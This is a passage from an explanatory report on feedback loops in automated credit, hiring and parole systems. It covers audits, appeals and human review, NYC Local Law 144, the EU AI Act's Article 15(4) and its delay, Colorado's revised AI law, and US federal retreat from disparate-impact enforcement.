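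The researchers generated the later outcomes in this test from a formula in which the prediction had a direct effect, so the experiment shows that the mathematics works when its assumptions hold. Weber and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if the world changes between collecting the data and using the model, which is a particular risk for a bank that waits two years for outcomes. The old system must also have had some chance of making every decision the new one might make, which would not be true of a bank that always used a strict cut-off. The guarantee concerns group averages, so some people in a protected group could still end up worse off.

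### Audits, appeals and human review

An audit doesn't break a feedback loop, but it can show that something needs to change. It has to report results by group and by job or loan product, because combined figures can hide disparities, as they did at pymetrics. To find amplification, an auditor must also repeat the same measurements over time, using outcomes that didn't come from an earlier model.

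Small organisations will struggle to detect a growing gap between groups. Suppose a lender approves 50 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B, and the gap widens from 30 to 36 points in a year. With 200 applicants from each group a year, the standard error of the change is about 6 points, so an auditor couldn't distinguish growth from chance. With 2,000 from each group, the standard error is 2 points and the growth would be clear.

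New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an independent annual audit of certain automated hiring tools. Employers must publish selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, and auditors can sometimes combine data from several employers, which can hide a problem at one of them.

Few employers have published an audit. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that largely replace or substantially assist human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. An employer with a poor result can decide that its tool isn't covered, so the published results may be better than those of hiring tools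 in general. Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

California has struggled with an even earlier step, finding out which systems are in use. State law requires an inventory of high-risk automated systems in state agencies. The first inventory listed none, although California's prisons were already using scores that predict reoffending. A later one listed six, probably because of changes in reporting as well as in use. An agency that doesn't list a system is unlikely to audit it for a feedback loop.

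Appeals work on individual cases. If a borrower gets a false default removed from her file, it no longer affects her current application or her next one. Successful appeals can also provide outcome data on people the model would have refused, though those who appeal may be better risks than those who don't. For both benefits, applicants need to know the real reason for a refusal, which Massachusetts alleged that Earnest sometimes failed to give. The organisation must also record the correction in the data the next model will use.

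Human review offers limited protection because people often follow biased recommendations. To correct them, a reviewer needs independent information, enough time and the power to overrule the score. Louisiana's parole board could overrule moderate scores until the 2024 law removed that power. No study appears to have followed an appeals process through several rounds of model retraining to measure whether the feedback loop weakens, so the argument for appeals rests mainly on fairness to individuals.

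### The European Union's rule on feedback loops

The EU's AI Act is unusual in naming feedback loops. Article 15(4) covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after they go into use (European Commission, *Article 15*). Developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and take suitable measures against any loops that remain.

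The rule covers only systems that continue to learn, so it misses a parole model that never changes, even though such a model can still feed a loop if high scores lead to closer supervision. It is also open to dispute whether the rule covers a bank that keeps its model fixed for a year and then replaces it with one trained on newer loans. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) treats feedback loops more broadly, as one way the data a model receives in use can drift from its training data.

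The duty does not yet apply to hiring and credit systems. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed it to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The same date applies to high-risk systems in law enforcement.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which would give developers a recognised way to show that they comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Supporters also presented the amendment as a way to reduce burdens and protect European competitiveness. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and postpone what she regards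 as excessive demands on high-risk systems without fixing them. The delay leaves applicants without the protection for another 16 months.

The amendment may make audits easier in the meantime. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the amendment extends the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. Auditors need such data to compare groups. A company without data on ethnicity, for example, can't directly measure a gap between ethnic groups.

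### Colorado and the US federal government

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. When Governor Jared Polis signed it, he objected that it regulated results regardless of intent. Lawmakers postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

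The new law drops the duty of care and the required impact assessments. It still requires notices to the people affected, explanations of unfavourable decisions, a chance to correct wrong data and a route to human review. Businesses had complained that the original duties were vague and costly, while consumer advocates wanted companies to look for discrimination before it harmed anyone. The new law can help a person with an error in her file, but it does less about a feedback loop that shuts out a whole group, because no single applicant can see a pattern across thousands of decisions.

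Federal policy has moved away from disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory because of its unequal effects, even if they are unintended. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to enforce it as little as the law allows. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission then moved to close its pending disparate-impact complaints by the end of September. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations it funds, which include many police and corrections agencies.

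In April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau adopted a rule, effective in July, under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not support disparate-impact claims. The bureau argues that the act lacks the language about effects that Congress used in employment law. Opponents reply that regulators and courts had accepted such claims for decades, and that lenders will now have less reason to look for a model that predicts equally well with smaller disparities.

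The wider dispute is about what equal treatment requires. In his order, the president argues that the threat of liability for unequal results pushes employers to consider race and undermines merit-based decisions. Defenders of disparate impact liability argue that it catches unnecessary barriers when discriminatory intent is absent or impossible to prove. Feedback loops usually involve no provable intent, since a lender can shut out a group through selective labels without meaning to.

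Federal agencies can't repeal the employment statute, which Congress amended in 1991 to include disparate impact explicitly. Workers can still sue under it, as the plaintiffs in the Workday case did. States can also enforce their own laws, as Massachusetts did against Earnest three months after the president's order.
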